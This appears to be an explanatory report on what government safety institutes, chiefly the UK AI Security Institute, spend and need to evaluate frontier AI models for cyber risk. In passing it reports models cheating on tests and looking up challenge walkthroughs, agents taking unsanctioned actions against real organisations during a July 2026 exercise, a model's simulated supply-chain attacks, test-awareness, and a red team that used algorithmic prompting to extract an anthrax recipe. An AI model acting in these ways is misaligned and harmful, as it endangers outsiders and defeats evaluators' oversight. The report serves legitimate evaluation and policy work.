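# What it costs a state to evaluate frontier AI models, and the expertise it needs

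## What a government evaluation of a frontier model consists of

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Suppose a developer plans to release one in a few weeks, and a health ministry wants to know whether it will make attacks on the country's hospitals easier. The developer has run its own tests, but it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. The ministry therefore needs someone else to design tasks that test for this risk, get access to the model, run it, check whether the scores mean what they appear to mean, and report back in time for the ministry to act. In several countries, a safety institute does this work. The term here means a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, whatever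 its official name.

These institutes are young. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and founded its AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The summit produced an agreement with leading developers on testing, and by May 2024 AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. In April 2024 AISI and its new American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The American institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its name again in 2026. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members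 renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### From the question to the report

"Attacks on hospitals" is too broad to test, so someone has to specify who attacks, with what skill, by which route, and where along that route a model would help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cybersecurity agency, and other security partners. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes the method. AISI and its partners pick scenarios that could do significant harm, such as attacks on critical national infrastructure. Then they list the capabilities a model would need in each scenario and how expert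 an attacker would have to be to draw those capabilities out. The result is a risk model, an account of how something a model can do could lead to harm in the world. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) notes that writing a detailed risk model often requires highly sensitive information about attackers. An institute without cleared staff can therefore have difficulty even before testing begins.

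France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by establishing which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice. If the ministry would do the same thing whatever the score, the institute can skip the test and use the time for other work.

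Evaluators next need tasks to give the model. Borrowing them is cheap, because many test sets are public and AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to survey the public sets first, but warns that a set may be saturated or that its questions may have leaked into a model's training data. A set is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them, and a leak inflates the model's score.

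Borrowed tasks only partly answer the hospital question. The usual cyber exercise is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Software can score it automatically, but it tests isolated skills, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. Evaluators can't build such a range in the weeks before a release, so AISI designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the results report, before the model arrives.

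Then the institute needs the model itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. A voluntary agreement usually sets the terms of access. In its 2024 account, AISI asked for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the public one, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers. It also wanted guarantees that the developer would not log its tests, since the logs would reveal the questions.

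Running the model is an engineering job. Staff wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or file manager and feeds the results back to it. They then adjust prompts and settings until the model performs about as well as a determined attacker could get it to, a process called elicitation. They have to tune the model's setup on one set of tasks and score it on another, and the Network's guide lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

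Testers also have to choose a token budget, the most text a model may read and write on one attempt. For the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, testers allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Performance was still rising at the limit, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, but a larger budget costs more money. A month later the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that the earlier version had not finished, in 3 of 10. A ministry's pre-release result therefore applies to one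 version of the model, and the developer may release another.

Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can itself put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access open and the developers' misuse filters off, which was then common practice. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm, but it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. This work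 took several teams, so an institute that wants to test dangerous capabilities also needs staff for containment.

After the run, people read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. They look mainly for cheating, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as reaching the goal by a shortcut that the task does not permit. Every model examined for AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026 attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When CAISI searched its old transcripts, it found that models had looked up walkthroughs of the cyber challenges online. Asking the models is little help, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI combines manual review with an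 automated monitor, which it acknowledges may miss cases. These checks delay the result, which is a problem when the release date is fixed. Skipping them can also make a capable model look weak, because evaluators may miss other faults that CAISI finds transcripts expose, such as a broken tool or a badly specified task.

A score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the measured performance of skilled people on the same task. In the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% on a set of open-ended biology questions and 48% on a chemistry set, so a model that scores 50% on either set does better than the average specialist. The baseline for The Last Ones is weaker because AISI only estimates, and has not measured, that the range would take a person about 20 hours.

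Strictly speaking, though, the ministry asked whether attacks become *easier*. Answering that requires an uplift study, which compares people working with the model to people working without it. AISI ran one in biology. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Uplift studies answer the ministry's question more directly than any other evaluation method, but they are slow, and AISI says it is impractical to run one for every area of concern.

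AISI concluded from the April evidence that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. It could not conclude the same about well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. To apply these findings to a particular hospital, the ministry would need someone who knows the hospital's network to judge whether it is weakly defended.

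The developer receives the technical findings, ideally early enough to repair its safeguards, while ministers need a shorter summary. Members of the Network agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* of February 2026. The institute's letter of 29 November 2026 to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, ran to four pages, and Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records him reading from it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Within hours, the press had reported its warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", including The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI is not a regulator, as techUK (2024) stressed, and its findings do not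 license systems or declare them safe or unsafe.

How much of the sequence fits before a release depends on how much time the evaluator has. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing that it was working towards. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they reveal something worrying, manual elicitation and some expert probing take another one to two weeks. Full expert testing, with uplift studies where needed, takes several more weeks. A ministry with a month's notice can expect to complete the first two tiers and perhaps start the third.

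### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Most of the steps above test capability, meaning whether the model can carry out the attack if someone directs it to. Such tests need subject experts, here professional hackers and network engineers, working with machine-learning engineers who can get the model to perform at its best. AISI forms such mixed teams for its expert probing because automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do.

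Tests of behaviour, or propensity evaluations, examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A hospital that hands its scheduling to an AI agent, for example, would want to know whether the agent would tamper with other systems to finish a job. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models had. A model may act differently when it recognises a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can be aware of the test without mentioning it. The work therefore needs experimenters who can build a convincing setting and vary one cue at a time, skills that a good hacker may lack.

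Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make the public version of a model help with something it should refuse. They require people who break defences professionally. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but the effort needed varies. Its 2025 trends report compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. Because the result is measured in expert effort, it depends on the experts' skill, and a mediocre team will make safeguards look stronger than they are.

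The ministry needs all three answers. Strong safeguards can keep a capable model out of most criminals' reach for a while, but they offer much less protection with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and retrain them.

### Staff, computing power, access and clearances

In the cases that follow, a sound evaluation depends on four things: skilled staff, computing power, access to the model and security clearances. An institute short of skilled staff can conclude that a model is incapable when the prompt was bad, or capable when it copied the answer. With too little computing power, it cuts runs short and understates what a patient attacker would achieve. Without the right kind of access to the model, it may record a refusal as an inability, or report its findings when attackers already have the model. If its staff lack security clearances, which permit them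 to handle classified information, they can test only for attacks they can imagine or read about, and hostile groups may be preparing others.

States meet these requirements to very different degrees. Four levels of capacity serve to compare them, each normally including the ones before it.

| Level | What the state does | What it can tell the health ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading others' results | Employs people who can judge evaluations by developers and foreign institutes | What others found, on networks that may not resemble its hospitals |
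| 2. Testing released and open-weight models | Runs its own tests on models that anyone can buy or download | Whether models already within attackers' reach can break into a replica of a hospital network |
| 3. Testing before release | Obtains models early, by agreement or by law | The same, with time to warn hospitals or press the developer for repairs |
| 4. Testing with classified knowledge | Has cleared staff build tests from intelligence about real attackers and weaknesses | Whether the model would help the groups that are targeting its hospitals |

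Level 1 takes more skill than the name suggests. Before drawing any conclusion about a hospital from the Mythos Preview result, a reader has to notice the token budget, the model version and the absence of defenders in the test. Readers can do this only if the evaluator has published such details. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute urges evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. Some details will always stay private, since publishing a set of attack tasks would help attackers and spoil the test.

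At level 2, a state can test only downloadable models, so its evaluations lag behind the frontier. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, which gives a rough measure of the lag for cyber skills. The state can, however, study downloadable models for as long as it likes and without anyone's permission.

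The order of the levels has one exception. A country with a strong intelligence service but no agreement with any developer could reach part of level 4 without level 3, by using classified knowledge to test only released models. Its tests would be realistic but too late to influence the release.

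## What one round of testing costs: the UK institute's cyber evaluations

AISI has published enough about its cyber tests for an outsider to estimate what a round costs. At 2026 prices, the computing costs a few thousand dollars per model, and most of the money goes to the people who build the tests and check the results. The computing cost could rise quickly, because it depends on the token budget (how many tokens a model may use), and AISI found in 2026 that small budgets make models look weaker than they are. Amounts below are in US dollars unless marked otherwise, and the totals are estimates.

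### What a larger token budget reveals

Until late 2025 testers had good reason to keep token budgets small, because models tended to get stuck early and extra tokens usually didn't help. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI worked with Irregular, a firm that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, to see whether this was still true. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, each a cycle in which the model acts and sees the result. AISI also gave the models a tool for condensing their earlier work, so that a long attempt would not exceed the amount of text a model can hold at once, and Irregular did something similar.

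Success rates kept rising with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. AISI found that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show the trend but too few to measure the success rates precisely.

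Extra tokens help more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with five attempts at each, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a set of software repairs, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points, and going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about as little on a set of medical questions. A tenfold increase added 11.7 points on hard mathematics, but there were only twelve problems and the uncertainty was almost as large as the gain. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

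The return on spending varies even within cybersecurity. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an independent comparison of security agents, success on a public set of capture-the-flag challenges rises with spending. On a defensive exercise, where the agent searches security logs for traces of an intruder, more expensive runs do not reliably do better, because the agent has often already missed the decisive clue and spends the extra money searching in the wrong place. An institute can therefore save money by setting a separate budget for each subject, but offensive cyber is the wrong budget to cut.

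McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources that reported scores on the non-cyber sets, and 42 of them did not state a token limit. A ministry relying on one of those 42 can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

### Why a cheap test misses the longest tasks

AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates horizons at different token budgets. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

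The explanation lies in how the tokens needed grow with the length of the task. AISI took 78 cyber tasks and found the fewest tokens that any of 11 models had used to solve each one. It did the same for 211 software tasks from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, using 20 models. In both collections the results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)^b

Here k is a constant and b, the exponent, is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, wasteful runs are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Individual tasks scatter widely around the line.

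A fixed token budget therefore limits the length of the tasks a model can complete. If b is 1 and a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a budget of 2.5 million is enough. A ten-hour task would need 20 million, so on the same budget any model would fail it, however capable, and would score the same zero as a model that lacked the skills for it. No model finished The Last Ones, which AISI puts at about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

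AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, which is at most 60-fold between a minute and an hour, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

When AISI raised the token budget 20-fold, the horizon grew by a factor of about seven. If tokens were the only obstacle, it should have grown by a factor of 20 to 70. The gap suggests that models also fail many long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

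The 14-hour estimate from July is uncertain because it comes from a statistical fit that extends slightly past AISI's longest task. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. The direction of the change is therefore much better supported than its size. AISI also reported that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. It keeps the low cap only to compare new models with old ones on equal terms. An institute that wants both a trend and a realistic estimate of danger has to pay for tests at two token limits.

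### A worked budget

The computing bill for a round of tests is a multiplication:

cost = models × tasks × repeats × cost per run

In the March study, with a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to as much as $20 for medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few of the hardest. If AISI's average also applies to the 78 tasks in the July analysis, testing one model ten times on each would cost 78 × 10 × $10, or $7,800. Five attempts per task, the number AISI used with this token limit in April, would cost $3,900. Testing six older models for comparison, also with ten attempts per task, would bring the total to $54,600.

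Repeated runs are worth paying for because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many runs.

Longer tasks cost more to run. In MirrorCode, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch and has used up to a billion tokens on the attempt. If AISI's average $10 run used its full allowance of 50 million tokens, it cost $0.20 per million, and a billion-token run at that rate would cost $200. This is a low estimate, because many runs presumably stopped early and so cost more per token. The most expensive run cost just under $60 for 50 million tokens, or about $1.20 per million.

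Published prices are higher still. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) quotes $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive Anthropic model from 2025. At that rate, a billion tokens cost $15,000. Few testers would pay that much, because an agent re-reads its own history at every step and developers charge less for stored text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the discounted price at around a tenth of the normal rate. If nine tenths of the tokens are stored text, the run costs $2,850. Both totals treat every token as input, but output costs five times the full input rate, so the real bill would be somewhat higher.

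| Type of run | Price per million tokens | Cost per run | One model, 78 tasks, 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 million tokens, AISI's average | $0.20 if fully used | $10 | $7,800 |
| Up to 50 million tokens, AISI's most expensive | $1.20 if fully used | under $60 | under $46,800 |
| 1 billion tokens, AISI's implied price | $0.20 | $200 | $156,000 |
| 1 billion tokens, list price with stored text | $2.85 | $2,850 | $2.2 million |
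| 1 billion tokens, full list price | $15 | $15,000 | $11.7 million |

The price per token affects the total more than anything else. It is the only thing that changes among the billion-token rows, and it changes the total by a factor of 75. The length of the run changes the total by a factor of 20, and doubling the repeats doubles it. The number of tasks is the least realistic entry, since nobody is likely to build 78 tasks that each take a person a week. Even ten would be ambitious. Running ten such tasks ten times each would cost $20,000 per model at AISI's implied price and $1.5 million at the full list price. A finance ministry should find out what its institute will pay per token before it debates how many models to test.

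Other projects suggest that $10 a run is ordinary. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that puts AI agents through standard tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. The tasks included web browsing and customer service. The project tested each combination once, and Hugging Face estimates that testing each one eight times would have cost about $320,000. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs based on prices from June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude 5 costing $1.43 per task on one software benchmark and $12.48 on another.

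The Leaderboard's accounts also show the cost of a poorly chosen scaffold, which the formula leaves out. On one web-browsing test, an agent built around one model cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while a different agent and model cost $171 and got 42%. Choosing the scaffold well can save more money than a discount on tokens.

### Whether the bill is rising

Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. Benchmarking as a whole became no cheaper, and on some tests it became more expensive. These figures come from science questions, mathematics and software repairs,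 and the data on software repairs are too sparse to rule out that the price didn't fall at all. AISI reports in *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) that its own evaluations are also getting longer and more expensive, while faster model releases leave less time to run them.

If prices keep falling at the measured rate, a round of testing that costs $156,000 today will cost between $15,600 and $31,200 in a year. Waiting is sensible for a state that tests only released models, but it doesn't help a ministry that wants a warning before release, and prices will fall for attackers too. Cottier argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the falling price is a reason to test early. A new ability becomes cheap soon after it first appears, so a government that skips the expensive test may discover the ability when many people can already afford it. He puts the cost of thorough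 and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year, a rough guess made in a short talk.

A better response is to test more efficiently. AISI's free tool optstop, which Pilditch explains in *Knowing When to Stop*, keeps sampling items whose results are uncertain and stops on those where the estimate is already precise or stable enough, rather than testing every item the same number of times. EarlyEval, the method of Shi and colleagues, shortens individual runs. They trained a program on more than 21,000 past attempts by AI agents to recognise when an attempt is likely to succeed or fail and end it at that point. It saved 13% to 26% of the steps and predicted the outcome correctly 89% to 97% of the time. Other researchers cut the number of tasks. This can reduce the computing 100-fold or more for question-and-answer tests, but Hugging Face puts the saving for agent tests at a factor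 of 2 to 3.5.

If an institute achieved both savings in full, with 3.5 times fewer tasks and 26% fewer steps, the $156,000 round would cost about $33,000. That saving is worthwhile, but it risks losing results on the hardest tasks. The task-cutting method keeps tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts, so it discards those that almost no model could solve. A program trained on the failures of older agents may also stop a newer model just before it succeeds. The 8% of tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens are the most likely to be lost. These methods preserve the ranking of models well, but a health ministry worried about its hospitals needs to know the hardest thing the newest model can do, which means counting the late successes.

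The most valuable shortcut would be to predict the result of an expensive run from a cheap one. AISI is working on this but still lists it as an open question. Prediction is difficult because the curves level off in different places. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models levelled off within the budget. The oldest apparently could get no further, while the newest had reached a high level of completion. The other three were still climbing. A forecaster who had seen only the early part of each curve would have had to guess which ones would level off, and where.

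### Building tests and replacing them

The formula starts with a set of tasks, which someone has to build. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes what a realistic network requires. An ordinary capture-the-flag challenge runs on a few Linux containers that can all connect to one another, and an engineer can set it up quickly. A corporate network has Windows machines, firewalls between departments and monitoring software. It also has plenty of mundane detail that an intruder must sift through, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is arranged. Containers can't reproduce much of this, so AISI bought powerful servers and ran full virtual machines on them. If the exercise involves industrial equipment, engineers may also have to imitate its controllers.

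Ready-made products were little help. Vendors had designed most of them to train people or to test earlier kinds of AI, and Ghanem found that they left out the open-ended exploration a real attack involves. He suggests that good ones are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably where they should be.

Suppose three specialists spend six months on one network, or about 3,120 hours in total. METR's pay rates give a rough idea of what their work would cost. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays the experts who attempt its tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At a combined $75 to $250 an hour, the specialists' work would cost between $234,000 and $780,000, excluding servers.

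AISI's current tests may not stay useful for long. Mythos Preview has completed both of its test networks, and it succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the narrower collection, even under the low token cap. AISI had already concluded in April that networks without defenders would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it is now building harder ones with active monitoring and incident response. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* argues for long scenarios on the ground that many single-task cyber benchmarks are close to saturation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, also calls for test environments with active defenders. Each of these improvements requires more engineers, who are already scarce.

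Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacing tests will keep getting more expensive. In their model, a test item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models. As AI models improve, useful items must get harder, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of a useful item rises faster and faster, but their model assumes this acceleration, and their evidence on experts' earnings comes from the platform of one company, micro1. AISI's experience supports the simpler claim that tests wear out and their replacements take more work.

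### Human baselines and transcripts

Public challenges come with free human baselines, because hundreds of competitors have already tried them. An institute that commissions private tasks to keep the answers from leaking has to pay people to attempt them and be timed. METR recruits people for this work mainly through its staff's professional networks. It asks for a degree from a leading university or more than three years' relevant work, and sets a qualifying task. Its recruits have about five years' experience on average.

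At METR's rates, one attempt at a 20-hour network costs $1,500 to $5,000. Three people spending an average of two hours on each of 78 tasks would cost $35,100 to $117,000. Three attempts at a week-long task would cost $9,000 to $30,000, and some of that money would be wasted, because a person who gives up after four days provides no completion time. These costs probably explain why AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. They probably also explain why it has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which determine whether a frontier model looks dangerous.

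Checking transcripts for cheating also takes paid staff time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does it by hand for all its published capability evaluations. At the rates The Decoder reports, a round of 780 runs would contain between 61 and 110 attempts to cheat. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each run, which is quick for a log of this length, reviewing the round takes 195 hours and costs $14,600 to $48,800, two to six times the computing bill. Software can do some of the reading, but someone still has to judge what it flags. CAISI built an AI tool for its search of old transcripts, and AISI has released one called Transect, which helps an evaluator follow an agent's work and decide what to look at closely. When AISI investigated its July incident, it used both automated scanning and experts, and reviewing 122 runs still took days.

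In a smaller exercise, the tokens cost little but interpreting some of the results took expert staff. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found a serious attack chain using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. Source code analysis had seemed likely to need little staff time, but it became the most demanding part because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important findings from the noise.

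### Uplift studies

Uplift studies use people in place of some of the computing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. The proportion who completed a core set of biology tasks did not differ significantly between those with AI and those without. In AISI's earlier study, by contrast, novices with AI were much better at writing a laboratory protocol, which is easier than carrying one out. A government that had paid only for the protocol-writing study could have been much more alarmed.

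The laboratory work makes such a trial expensive. If each participant spent 40 hours in the laboratory, the trial would require 6,120 hours of paid, supervised work. At an assumed $50 an hour to cover participants' pay, materials, space and supervision, that would cost about $306,000.

Even a trial of this size has limited precision. If 10% of people complete the tasks without AI, a trial of 153 people in two equal groups would, by the usual statistical standards, reliably detect a rise to about 28%. Detecting a rise to 20%, still a doubling, would take about 400 people. A null result from the smaller trial therefore does not rule out an effect that a health ministry would care about.

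Uplift studies are also slow. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. No developer is likely to delay a release that long, so an uplift study can inform general policy on a kind of risk but will rarely determine what to do about a particular model.

### Which costs dominate

The table lists the estimates for one round of testing on one model. The hours are assumptions, and an institute with its own records should use those instead.

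| Item | Basis | Estimated cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 780 runs at $10 | $7,800 | Every model |
| Transcript review | 15 minutes per run | $14,600–48,800 | Every model |
| Human baselines | 3 people, 2 hours per task on average | $35,100–117,000 | Once per set of tasks |
| One realistic network | 3 specialists for 6 months | $234,000–780,000 | Until models outgrow it |
| Uplift trial | 153 people for 40 hours at $50 | $306,000 | When a risk justifies it |

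If the tasks and the network can be used to test ten models before they need replacing, each model's share of the labour cost is $42,000 to $138,000, excluding any uplift trial. That is 5 to 18 times the computing cost. An institute that tests fewer models pays more for each one, because the cost of building the tasks and the network stays the same.

Computing would cost more than people once the average run cost between $53 and $178. AISI's average was $10 in March 2026. If it rises as fast as Gundlach and colleagues measured for frontier models, it will reach that point between seven months and two and a half years later. Longer tasks would also raise the cost of people, which could delay the change. A government setting up an institute now should expect to spend most of its testing money on people for the first year or so, and should avoid fixing its computing budget for longer than that.

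Buying tokens is also faster than hiring engineers. An institute with an account and a budget can buy a billion tokens the same afternoon, but it may need months to hire an engineer who can build a convincing hospital network and notice when a model has cheated its way through it. Hospitals compete for the same engineers.

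## The United Kingdom: a large institute inside government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year, while a round of cyber tests costs less than $150,000 per model, excluding any uplift trial. Most of the difference pays for what a state has to maintain between rounds, such as specialists, test networks and working relationships with developers, and for research other than testing. AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind in a June 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

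### The budget

The figure of £66 million per financial year comes from the AI Security Institute's description of itself in mid-2026. In its 2025–26 annual report, published in July 2026, AISI's parent department set aside £240 million for AISI from its research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2026). That averages £60 million a year, 9% less than £66 million even before inflation. AISI may receive administrative money on top of its research funding, in which case there is no cut.

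The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a third figure of £360 million in total government backing. If that includes the £240 million, the remaining £120 million covered the 29 months from AISI's founding to March 2026, or about £50 million a year. That would mean the budget grew quickly and has now levelled off.

All three figures are budgets. DSIT's accounts show that the department and its agencies spent £15.5 billion of a planned £16.4 billion in 2025–26, but the breakdown by main area does not list AISI, whose £66 million would be about 0.4% of the total. The department's AI group spent £21.3 million less than its capital budget that year because of a supercomputer project, so AISI could also have spent less than its budget.

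Spending on the AI Security Institute (AISI) will become harder to track. In July 2026 ministers announced that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported, while the public research funder UKRI went to a new business and science department. At the end of November AISI's website still listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

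### The teams

AISI and DSIT both say the institute has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total, but that figure probably leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams.

The technical staff have very different skills. The cyber team builds and runs the test networks. The chemistry and biology team needs scientists who can judge what a model ought to refuse to explain. The human influence team runs large experiments on persuasion, one of which appeared in *Science*. Others work on alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend), control (how to oversee a model that doesn't), and autonomy, which includes whether a model could copy itself or do its own AI research. In June 2026 AISI was also hiring for a team on model transparency. Engineers maintain the software and research platform that all the teams use.

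The safeguards team attacks the defences of public models. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, leads its red team. The New York Times watched four of the red team's members ask a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has also run what ministers call the largest red-teaming study of AI agents to date. The study found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors including finance and healthcare, according to a June 2026 parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, 2026).

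If AISI divided 100 people evenly among ten such areas, each team would have ten members. A virologist can't fill in for a hacker, so losing two or three people can seriously weaken a team even when the institute looks large.

### Pay and recruitment

AISI pays its technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for an AISI post, lists five levels.

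| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 |

At the top level the allowance is larger than the base salary. The allowance lets AISI pay more than the government's usual rates for digital specialists without changing anyone's civil service grade. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, which is a drawback for staff. In a later advertisement the base salary for level 3 had risen to £39,850, but the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so total pay was still £65,000 to £75,000.

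Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Even the director earns little more than a senior researcher. The institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500, and the top of that range is only 12% above level 7.

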